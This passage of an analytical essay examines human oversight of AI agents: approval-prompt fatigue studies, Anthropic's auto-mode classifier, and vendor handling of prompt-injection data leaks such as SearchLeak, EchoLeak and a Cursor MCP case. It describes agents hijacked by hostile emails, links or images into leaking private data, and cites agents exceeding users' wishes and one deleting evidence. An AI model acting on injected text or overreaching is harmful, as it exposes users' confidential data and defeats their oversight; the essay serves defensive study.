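Anthropic was also justifying a product change. It built the classifier and had a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, since it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The announcement doesn't give the number of harmless commands that the testers or the classifier refused in the experiment. That number matters because a reviewer could catch every dangerous command by refusing all commands, but such a reviewer would be useless.

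Anthropic had published some of the missing figures earlier, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic wrote that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and the August announcement still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The experiment supports the claim that the classifier does better than people's ordinary clicking, but it did not test careful reviewers separately.

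Anthropic also reports data from real use. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

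### What an approval rate can't show

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in its earlier post. Because the right approval rate depends on how many requests are dangerous, these figures alone are weak evidence that people click without reading, though they are often taken as proof.

Let *p* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *d* the share of dangerous requests that a reviewer refuses, and *f* the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses by mistake. The approval rate is then 1 − *pd* − (1 − *p*)*f*. An approval rate gives one number for three unknowns. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 requests are dangerous:

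| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 97.0% |
| Catches 13.6% of dangers, no false alarms | About 4 | 0 | 99.6% |
| Refuses 3% of requests at random | About 1 | About 29 | 97.0% |

The perfect reviewer and the random one have the same approval rate, and the reviewer who misses most of the dangerous requests differs from them by less than three points. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, as may be the case in routine coding, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users who approved 97% would then be refusing many harmless requests, perhaps because they wanted the job done another way. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because users may have become less attentive or Claude may have proposed fewer things worth refusing.

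Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people read the plans, but it doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous one, since a programmer can reject a plan because it describes the wrong feature.

The settings people choose are better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point switched off the prompts or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which left them without prompts where they could have caught a dangerous request. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

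*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One of the 18 people interviewed for the paper complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which they said defeated the point of being faster.

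*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports worse habits in a much smaller group. Of 16 people, 3 said they read prompts carefully and 13 said they used the "Always Allow" button just to make prompts go away. Both sets of answers describe people's own habits, and people may overstate how careful they are. To measure how often people catch a harmful request, a researcher has to plant one and count how many people stop it.

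### A test in which people did better

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went further than they should have. Participants who had to approve each action refused about 60% of the overreaching actions they saw, letting through 96 of 238 (40.3%). Anthropic's testers, who were shown fewer harmful requests, had refused 13.6% of them.

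Several differences in design could explain the gap. Yan's participants reviewed only eighteen actions, too few to tire them. More than a third of the actions were bad, so participants soon learned that they were expected to refuse some, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among routine prompts. Yan's participants also only had to supervise, while Anthropic's were busy with a coding task. In all these respects, an assistant in daily use is more like Anthropic's test. The comparison also shows that people have no fixed detection rate. Even in Yan's easier conditions, they approved two in five overreaching actions.

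### When the agent itself misleads the user

A permission prompt shows the user that there is a decision to make, but in leaks that begin with a hidden instruction, the assistant usually presents a finished answer without asking the user for anything. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an attacker has compromised the agent they are working with. They recruited 303 people online and gave each person three of nine scenarios.

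| Participant's task | What the compromised agent did |
|---|---|
| Write a cover letter | Produced a poor letter |
| Choose the best job candidate | Changed the ranking |
| Prepare a medical report | Skewed the diagnosis |
| Judge a candidate's code | Reasoned wrongly about its quality |
| Answer a question with sources | Lost the use of a tool |
| Find a software library | Suggested a malicious one |
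| Book appointments and travel | Revealed private information from an unrelated task |
| Review and answer email | Sent private information in a reply, then deleted the evidence |
| Choose a means of transport | Inflated one price to favour another seller |

The participants' instructions described only the work. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. This measure is generous and doesn't require participants to have prevented anything. For a stricter measure, the researchers counted only those who could also describe what had gone wrong.

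Each participant also saw one of three kinds of warning. The table shows the share of technical experts and of everyone else who noticed something.

| Warning | All | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| An alert that interrupts when the output looks suspicious | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

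With the notice alone, only 2.7% identified the attack correctly, and with the interrupting alert 17.2% did.

The 8.6% is probably a share of tasks, although Li and colleagues describe it as a share of participants. Elsewhere they count 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having perceived an attack, about twice as many as the table's rates would imply if they were shares of participants. The paper is also inconsistent about how many people saw each warning. One passage gives three groups of about 100, but the results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. The ranking of the three warnings is plausible, but the exact effect of each is uncertain.

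Li and colleagues call the lower scores of technical people the "Expert's Paradox". They suggest that experts judge the quality of an agent's output but trust the way it works. In the scenario with the malicious library, none of the experts noticed the problem, compared with 8.1% of the others. But the overall differences are only three or four points, in groups as small as 21 people, so they could easily be due to chance. The data support only the weaker conclusion that technical expertise gave people no visible protection.

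The email scenario is closest to Hanna's case because the agent read a hostile message and sent private information to an outsider. With only the notice, 9.3% of people spotted something wrong. The interrupting alert raised that to only 15%, and by then the agent had already sent the reply.

### Why people miss harmful requests

A person may miss a harmful request because they don't look at it, look but assume the agent is right, or look sceptically but lack the facts. These failures often occur together but need different remedies. Repeating a warning may help someone who wasn't looking, but it won't help someone whose prompt leaves out the important part.

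#### Inattention

The command in Anthropic's experiment was in plain view and clearly dangerous, which is the clearest sign that testers were not paying attention. Most of them presumably could have recognised it if they had read it carefully. In the study by Li and colleagues, only 24% of those who got the notice at the start said they had noticed it. One participant said they were "more focused on solving problems".

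*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined how attention returns and fades. Thirty-six people used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that the checks missed in two. Although the researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%).

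Participants seemed more alert for a short while after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had six people, so the result is only suggestive. It is consistent with a problem in designing approval prompts, which are hard to get right because nearly all requests are harmless and each harmless one gives the user another reason to relax.

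#### Misplaced trust

Dissanayake and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were that each solution met the requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence barely changed in the second half of the session, although they had seen the results of the first half. An employer therefore can't use staff's confidence to judge whether they are catching problems.

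In the study by Li and colleagues, 75.3% of participants felt confident beforehand that they could perceive problems with AI, but this confidence made no measurable difference to whether they did. During the task, participants noticed something 23.2% of the time when they had little trust in the correctness of the agent's work, compared with 7.0% when they trusted it more. Part of this difference may be because noticing an error made them trust the agent less. Trust measured before the experiment avoids this problem, but the paper's analyses of it disagree. One found no effect, while another found that people who perceived an attack had started out slightly more sceptical.

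Li and colleagues suggest that people who have given an agent a job mostly want to know whether the job is done, and are less likely to ask whether the result is safe than they would be with an unexpected email. Warnings can make the problem worse, because some participants who missed the attack took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected and said they trusted it more.

#### Missing information

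Even an attentive and suspicious user can't refuse a request because of a danger the screen doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 31 of them, approval prompts showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A short command that runs a set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Another 80 reports involved automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

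*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang et al., 2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Technical users can judge such a command, but other people typically can't. Some prompts contain only a request to allow an action, with no context. Summaries of changes and plans give users much more information, but products attach them to file edits and whole plans, and seldom to the individual commands that make up most requests.

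Users sometimes have the information they need but don't know what to look for. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* went beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect. In 23 of those 65, their checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but they misread it in 5 of them. Advanced programmers fixed more of the silent defects (57.1%) than beginners did (16.7%), though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

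That need not contradict the expert results from Li and colleagues, because the tasks differed. A good programmer can find a fault in code by reasoning about it, but programming skill is much less useful for discovering that a stranger's email has changed an agent's goal.

### Which designs helped

#### Warnings

Of the three warnings, the interrupting alert helped most, raising the share of people who noticed something by 16 points compared with the notice at the start. The gain depended on how easily people could check the answer. The share rose from 6.3% to 40% in the cover letter scenario and from 9.8% to 50% in the web search scenario. In the transport scenario, where checking meant going through travel options in detail, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%.

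An alert of this kind also needs software that can detect suspicious output. The software in the experiment could do this because the researchers had written the attacks. A product with a detector that good could block the output without asking the user. Even with the alert, users in the experiment noticed nothing in three out of four cases.

#### Supervising an agent instead of doing the task

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied dark patterns, which are website designs that manipulate visitors, such as pre-ticked boxes or hidden terms. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks on such sites and watched a recording of OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, doing another eight. While watching, they could stop the agent or let it carry on.

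Results were generally better with supervision. The share of people who avoided the manipulation rose from 33% to 80% for pre-ticked boxes and from 45.5% to 82% for trick questions. The simple average across the 16 designs rose from 72% to 85%. According to the paper's text, supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its results table shows 10 improvements, 4 ties and 2 declines. Each percentage is based on only about a dozen people.

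Much of the improvement may be due to Operator. When Tang and colleagues tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user in the other 5. With human supervisors, avoidance was above 90% in each of those 11 tasks but ranged from 25% to 82% in the other 5. So people did worst in the tasks where Operator had left the decision to them, which included an unnecessary registration and a request to disclose personal information.

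Supervisors were also less aware of the manipulation. They reported noticing none in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several had looked only at the item the agent selected. Thirteen had to guess why it made a choice, and one assumed that it had picked the cheapest product. People often avoided harm by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, but they would have no such cue if a hijacked assistant behaved normally.

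#### Rules and plans made in advance

Yan tested a possible remedy for people who might tire of answering prompts by having some participants write four rules for the agent before it started work. In the initial randomised sample of 94 people, those with rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10 to 40 points. The interval is wide because only 16 people in that sample had written rules.

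According to Salerno and colleagues, Yan's participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to make those decisions when prompted. When prompted, people with rules approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% for people without rules. They may have felt that the rules already protected them. Yan cautions that this comparison can't establish a cause, because it leaves out the actions that the rules settled without a prompt. A third design, with automated review, didn't help people answer prompts either. People using it approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

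In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The agent took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people using those strategies were not correspondingly better at stopping such an action once it was visible. Chen and colleagues conclude that people intervened when they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement, and that having more controls was not enough.

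Narrower permissions also limit the damage without requiring anyone to spot an attack. In *Options, Not Clicks*, users of a system called ConLeash could permit an action within stated limits, for example sending email only to addresses at one company. They chose limited permissions 46.3% of the time, 3.5 times as often as users of the ordinary prompts. If Hanna had set such a limit, the assistant could not have emailed her firm's price to a stranger, even after a hurried approval.

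#### Clearer records and feedback

Agents often show a record of their steps so that users can check them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a new interface for this and tests how well people found the agent's errors with it. People took less time and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The time saved is useful because people may be more willing to do a quicker check, but the added confidence is less welcome without better accuracy.

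The largest gain in *Looks Fine to Me* came after participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. They fixed 27.8% of silent defects before this feedback and 51.4% afterwards. About 92% of tasks in both rounds included some extra checking, but after the feedback participants aimed their checks better and interpreted the results better. Practice may account for part of the gain, and participants now had reason to suspect traps in the tasks. Everyday users rarely get such feedback about stolen data.

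### From commands to links

None of these experiments tested whether people would follow a link in an assistant's answer, so their percentages don't predict how many would click. Some differences suggest that people would do worse with links. Anthropic's testers were asked an explicit question and could see the whole dangerous command. Users aren't asked anything before they follow a link, and they don't see its address unless they look for it.

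Other differences suggest fewer leaks. People see far fewer links in a day than programmers see permission prompts, so fatigue should matter less. Their own data is also at stake. And they can ignore a link below a summary, while a coding agent's user has to approve a request to continue working. Hanna might ignore the link merely because she was busy, and the price would be as safe as if she had been suspicious.

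The reasons people miss harmful requests carry over to this setting better than the measured rates do. Misplaced trust probably carries over most directly, because people place it in the assistant's answer, whatever form the harmful request takes. The false sign-in link in Slack AI's answer appeared in reply to the developer's own question, much as the misleading answers did in the study by Li and colleagues. Programming skill helped people find defects in code but would help less here, because a programmer may read web addresses more easily than Hanna does but still needs a reason to read one.

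When a link opens a genuine assistant with a request already entered, people miss harmful requests mainly because they lack information, so training them to pay closer attention would do little to help. If the assistant displayed the request and waited for approval, the experiments with permission prompts would better indicate how often people would catch a harmful one.

They are also a fairer guide to warnings that appear before a link opens, such as OpenAI's, which displays the address. If these warnings stay rare, people may read them more carefully than they read the fiftieth prompt of a coding session. But a long web address is as hard for most people to interpret as a raw command.

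## Whether the user's click shifts the blame

If a warning displays a web address and the user opens it anyway, the vendor can say that the user had a choice. Critics of human oversight object that requiring a click or approval turns a fault in the product into a mistake by the user, even if the user had no realistic chance of recognising the danger. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers, the organisations that deploy agents, and users should share the work of oversight, but that it "currently falls almost entirely on users". Vendors tell people to check what an agent does but give them almost no means of doing so.

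The attacker is most to blame for a theft, so the dispute is about who else should have prevented it. Outsiders cannot easily establish a vendor's motives, but they can check the consequences of the charge. If it is right, we would expect vendors to treat flaws that need a click as less serious, and to mention the user's part when they decline to fix one. We would also expect the approvals to give users less control than they seem to.

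### How a click lowers the severity score

The security industry rates flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. The vendor of the product usually works out the score, following rules owned by FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports security incident teams. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*, the base score combines exploitability, which is how easily an attacker can use the flaw, with impact, which is the harm that follows. The formula for exploitability is:

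Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Each factor has a fixed set of values. An attack over the internet gets 0.85, an attack of low complexity 0.77, and an attacker who needs no account 0.85. User interaction is 0.85 if nobody besides the attacker has to take part and 0.62 if someone does. A required click therefore lowers the exploitability score by 27%, whatever the other values are.

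Microsoft's record for SearchLeak, the one-click attack on the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot, has exactly these values, with user interaction marked as required. It rates the impact on confidentiality as high, which has the value 0.56, and records no effect on the integrity of data or the availability of the service. The flaw also stays within one security scope, a condition that determines which impact formula applies. The calculation is then short:

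| | With the click | Without the click |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835 | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887 |
| Impact | 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595 | 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595 |
| Sum | 6.430 | 7.482 |
| Base score, rounded up to the next tenth | 6.5 | 7.5 |

Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 count as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and anything higher as critical. Needing a click thus lowered SearchLeak's rating from high to medium. The right-hand column matches a real case, CVE-2026-26164, another flaw that exposed data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft scored it 7.5 in May 2026. Its values were the same as SearchLeak's, except that it needed no user interaction.

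The value 0.62 comes from fitting the formula to severity ratings, not from measuring how often people click. FIRST's working group sorted real flaws into severity bands, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte to adjust the formula until most scores fell into the intended bands, accepting errors of up to half a point. The user interaction metric has only two settings, so following a genuine Microsoft link counts the same as installing a program after several warnings. Analysts can't record whether the victim could have recognised the danger.

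A lower score therefore means that the attack is harder because it depends on another person, not that this person was at fault. Most readers see only the word "medium", so they can easily confuse the two. An employer who repairs the highest-scoring flaws first could also leave a one-click flaw for later, although customers had nothing to repair in the case of SearchLeak, because Microsoft fixed it on its own servers.

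#### Microsoft's own scale

Microsoft called SearchLeak "Critical", the top rating on its own scale. Microsoft's *Security Update Guide FAQs* defines severity as the maximum potential impact of an attack and lists it separately from the CVSS score. The Next Web attributes the lower CVSS score to the user's click.

SearchLeak's Critical rating is more severe than Microsoft's published definitions suggest. Microsoft's general definition covers flaws that let an attacker run code without user interaction, but SearchLeak didn't let an attacker run code, and it required a click. A 2024 version of Microsoft's classification for AI systems gives the rating to prompt injection that steals another user's data without user interaction. The SearchLeak notice gives no reason for the rating. At least in this case, Microsoft did not use the click to play down its own flaw.

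Microsoft's severity rules for Windows may offer a clue, though they don't cover Copilot. Under these rules, "extensive user interaction", such as typing in a web address or clicking through decision dialogs, can lower a severity rating. Clicking a link in an email counts as a normal, simple action and doesn't lower the rating.

The same rules also contain the best support for the charge. A flaw that compromises a computer during common use is rated Critical if the user gets no warning or prompt, and "Important", one level lower, if the user gets one. According to Microsoft's note, the lower rating requires only "that a prompt of some form exists", regardless of its quality or how likely users are to click through it. A vendor that followed this rule for AI agents could lower a flaw's official severity by adding a dialog, even if nobody read it.

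#### EchoLeak and CoSnitch

Of two Copilot flaws, EchoLeak needed no click and scored 9.3, while SearchLeak needed one and scored 6.5. The click accounts for only about one of the 2.8 points between them. The table applies FIRST's formulas to the published values to show what each score would have been if the user's part alone had been different.

| Flaw and scorer | Click required | Impact | Score | Score if the click were reversed |
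|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft | No | High on confidentiality, low on integrity; changed scope | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| EchoLeak, US National Vulnerability Database | No | High on confidentiality | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft | Yes | High on confidentiality | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| CoSnitch, Microsoft | Yes | High on confidentiality, integrity and availability | 8.8 | 9.8 |

The rest of EchoLeak's lead comes from Microsoft's judgements that the attack could also alter some data and that it had a "changed scope", meaning the harm spread from the flawed component to one under a separate security authority. It isn't obvious why Microsoft applied changed scope to EchoLeak but not to SearchLeak, since both attacks took the victim's email and files out of Copilot through another Microsoft service.

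The National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue, made neither judgement. It separately scored EchoLeak at 7.5, as reproduced in Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Two competent scorers thus disagreed by 1.8 points about the same flaw, which is more than a click changes the score of any flaw in the table.

Both scorers agreed that EchoLeak needed no user interaction. FIRST reserves that rating for flaws that an attacker can exploit "without interaction from any user", but the EchoLeak victim did have to ask Copilot a question. The scorers evidently regarded the question as normal use of the product. Opening a link is also normal use of a browser, so the distinction between the two attacks is more a matter of convention than the scores suggest.

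CoSnitch, which Varonis found in the consumer version of Copilot, needed a click just as SearchLeak did, but scored 2.3 points more. The whole difference comes from the impact ratings, because Microsoft rated CoSnitch's possible harm to integrity and availability as high, along with the harm to confidentiality. The integrity rating makes sense, because Varonis also showed that an attacker could change what Copilot permanently remembers about a user. The availability rating is harder to understand, because Varonis describes nothing that would make Copilot unavailable, and Microsoft's notice classes the flaw as information disclosure.

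A flaw that requires a click can also receive a critical score. Microsoft gave CVE-2026-24307, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a 9.3, the same score as EchoLeak. The flaw required user interaction but had a changed scope.

### How vendors answered the people who reported flaws

One vendor, Microsoft, has openly cited the user's part as a reason not to act. When it closed Checkmarx's report on Copilot Chat in November 2025, it mentioned that the attack required several non-default user actions. Three other refusals are quite different from one another, though they look similar.

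PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* is about the viewer where developers read their AI applications' output. Even if an application detected and blocked a hostile image, the viewer loaded it when a developer opened the conversation, which sent out the customer's data. PromptArmor reported this on 17 November 2025, followed up four times, and received the reply "Not applicable" on 4 December.

OpenAI had not seen the report, because Bugcrowd had handled it on the company's behalf. After PromptArmor published its findings, OpenAI confirmed the flaw, and on 22 January 2026 it reopened the report and indicated that a fix was under way. The answer therefore shows a failure in screening, not a view that users were to blame.

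The flaw itself is a bigger problem for human oversight than the reply is. The developer triggered the leak by inspecting a conversation that the application had flagged as suspicious, and the data would have stayed safe if the developer had ignored the flag.

Google's reply concerned Antigravity, its programming tool with a built-in AI agent. In November 2025 a pseudonymous researcher reported that the tool could leak data by displaying an image, and wrote that Google had classed this as "intended behavior". Willison, who quotes the researcher, later added that a Google page for people who report bugs listed data exfiltration through prompt injection among Antigravity's "known issues". Google said there that it was working on a fix but would not pay rewards for further reports. Google didn't blame the user in either answer. The two answers are hard to reconcile unless the first meant only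 that the software was displaying images as designed, which would be accurate but wouldn't make the leak acceptable.

The reply from Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, comes closest to shifting the blame to the user. Users can connect the agent to other services through MCP servers, a common kind of connector. The security company Zenity Labs showed that a hostile support request could enter a company's task tracker and lead the agent to leak a secret. According to Willison, Cursor called this a known issue and said it always recommends that users "review each MCP server before installation" and use only those that access trusted content.

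This advice would have done little for the victim. The connector led to the company's own task tracker, which most people would consider trustworthy, and the hostile text could arrive long after a user had reviewed and installed the connector. Willison objects more broadly that attackers have too many ways to get text in front of a model for users to keep it all out. Cursor is right that it doesn't control what other companies' connectors supply, but the advice does nothing to limit what Cursor's own agent may send out, which Cursor does control.

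#### Vendors that made repairs

Superhuman, Salesforce and Anthropic all responded to similar reports by changing their products.

An older case is a better test of whether the user's action shifts the blame, because the victim had to do much more than click. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* describes an image leak in a Microsoft site for trying out models. The site couldn't fetch outside content at the time, so the user would normally have had to paste in the hostile text by hand. Rehberger, who reported the leak, rated it only medium severity. Microsoft completed a fix on 13 September 2023, about seven weeks after his report, though it could easily have called the leak the user's mistake. At the time, OpenAI was still declining to fix the image leak in ChatGPT.

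Repair times weakly support the idea that vendors give a flaw lower priority when it requires a click. Microsoft took five to eight months to fix Reprompt and CoSnitch, which required a click, and about four months or less to fix EchoLeak and the ReLeak flaws, which did not. But these are few cases, and some flaws are harder to fix. Slack patched its one-click leak within a week, while Hugging Face did not respond to a report of a leak that needed no click. Publicity and the competence of whoever reads the reports may matter more than the click.

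### What a person has to see before an approval counts

Designers of digital signatures have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. A person reads a contract on a screen, but the computer signs a file, so faulty or hostile software could display one text and sign another. The principle "what you see is what you sign" requires the displayed content to match what the signature covers. If they differ, the signature shows that somebody pressed a button, but not that they agreed to what was signed.

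Some banking devices and hardware wallets (small devices that hold the keys to cryptocurrency) apply the principle with a screen of their own. A protected chip sends the payment details directly to that screen, so the owner can check that the recipient and amount are what they intended, even if an attacker has taken over the computer.

In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) applies the principle to AI agents, whose approval requests can misdescribe the action the user is approving. Weng proposes that separate, trusted software should observe the real action, write the description and make the approval valid only for that action.

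Microsoft's Windows rules already treat a comparable fault as the product's responsibility. If an attacker can make a dialog name a program other than the one that will run, Microsoft rates the flaw as Important even though the user clicked, because users must rely on the display to make a valid decision. The same reasoning would apply to an agent's approval request.

Truthful descriptions are difficult to produce, however, because an agent's actions are often harder to understand than a bank transfer. Weng built a partial prototype that asks for approval whenever it can't determine what a command would do. It could not explain 87% of 28,798 examples of normal commands, so a user would have faced a prompt for most of them. It also let through 10% of 1,330 documented misuses without warning. Trusting more programs would reduce the prompts but let more misuses through. An approval system that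 gives only truthful descriptions could therefore make approval fatigue worse, at least with tools like this one.

An accurate display also doesn't guarantee that anyone understands it. Weng leaves that question to future experiments. Mitchell and colleagues find the same gap in official rules, which list what an overseer must be able to do but rarely address whether a person could do it at every decision.

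Someone who gets a confusing prompt at least knows there is a decision to make. Hanna doesn't know this when she clicks a link in her summary, so she can't have agreed to send her firm's price limit. OpenAI's link warning is an improvement because it presents the transfer as a decision. Her click would count as meaningful consent if she could also recognise her price in the address and refuse without abandoning her work.

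### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which they had little control, which protects the technology's reputation. She named this pattern after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. They did make mistakes, but the display did not show the fact they most needed, that the valve was still open. Another is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed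 sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft whose state they did not understand.

A crumple zone can arise by accident, because the operator touched the controls last and is therefore the easiest person to identify. Elish does not claim that companies set out to deflect blame onto operators, or that operators are always blameless.

The Microsoft flaws only partly fit her description. The victim was the last person to act and had little control over what followed. But Microsoft didn't criticise users in its notices, and it told customers they didn't need to take any action. The blame stayed with the product, probably because researchers found the flaws first and could show exactly which component had failed.

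An ordinary incident inside a company might go differently. The records of the RovoBlast attack looked like a user's own research. If Hanna's firm lost a negotiation and searched its logs, it might find that her account had opened the supplier's link, or that she had approved a request, and stop there. This is a guess, because the disclosed one-click leaks were demonstrations. The risk of blaming the user is greatest when a leak leaves little evidence except the user's click.

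### Green's objection to oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to supervise or approve algorithmic decisions, for example on criminal sentences or welfare benefits. He argues that people can't do what the policies expect, since the evidence suggests they tend to defer to the algorithm when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. He also argues that the policies make faulty systems seem acceptable, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person overseeing the system. Responsibility then moves from those who chose and built the system to front-line staff.

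Green does not rule out a role for people, but he wants to put the burden of proof on the agency. It should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and should show by experiment that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review that evidence before the system goes into use.

His argument doesn't fully apply to AI assistants. A judge who relies on a risk score is deciding about somebody else, who has no say in it, whereas Hanna chose to use an assistant and benefits from it. But her colleague, whose email contained the price, made no such choice. Mitchell and colleagues add that the user of an agent is in one respect worse off than a professional overseer, because the user is also trying to get a job done.

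A vendor that counts a confirmation dialog as protection could be expected to show that it works by planting harmful requests and publishing how many people refuse them. Anthropic did this for Claude Code, and the low refusal rate helped justify replacing most of the confirmation prompts. Windows' severity rules require no such evidence, since they count any prompt as protection.

### What the click is good for

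The click still matters. SearchLeak, unlike EchoLeak, worked only if somebody followed a link, and some people would have ignored it or asked a colleague about it. Under Microsoft's Windows rules, interaction also matters because it slows an attack and so separates a contained problem from one that can spread by itself.

How much protection the need for a click gives depends on whom the attacker is after. Suppose one employee in ten would click. An attacker who needs Hanna's mailbox in particular will probably fail, but one who would accept any mailbox at her firm and writes to 20 people has an 88% chance of getting at least one click, if the recipients decide independently. Discounting the risk because the attack needs a click is therefore more reasonable for one person than for a large organisation.

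Even a large allowance for difficulty would not determine who should make the repair. Microsoft could close SearchLeak once, on its own servers, for every customer. Otherwise, each customer would have had to teach all its staff to distrust links to Microsoft. When a vendor can remove a danger with much less effort and more reliably than its users can avoid it, their ability to avoid it is a poor reason to leave it in place. Asking users for some care is fairer when the vendor can't repair a flaw without removing something people need, such as links to outside sites in Gemini's answers, provided that users get a warning that makes care possible.

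Users also know things that software doesn't. Hanna knows whether she was expecting an offer from a supplier, whether the negotiation is over, and whether an ordinary-looking figure is the one her firm must keep secret. Users also know their own wishes best, and Anthropic's classifier missed some cases in which Claude had gone beyond them. A system that never consulted Hanna would sometimes block a harmless page she needed and sometimes send something that only she would have recognised as confidential.

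People may want the final say for reasons unrelated to attackers. If Hanna's assistant drafts an offer to a supplier, she will probably want to read it before it goes out, because it commits her firm and carries her name. She can reasonably take responsibility for this decision, because she knows she is making it and she understands prices and suppliers. If the mail program displays the actual message and recipient, she also sees what she is approving. She has none of these advantages when an image loads in her browser, or when a link has her price limit hidden in its address.
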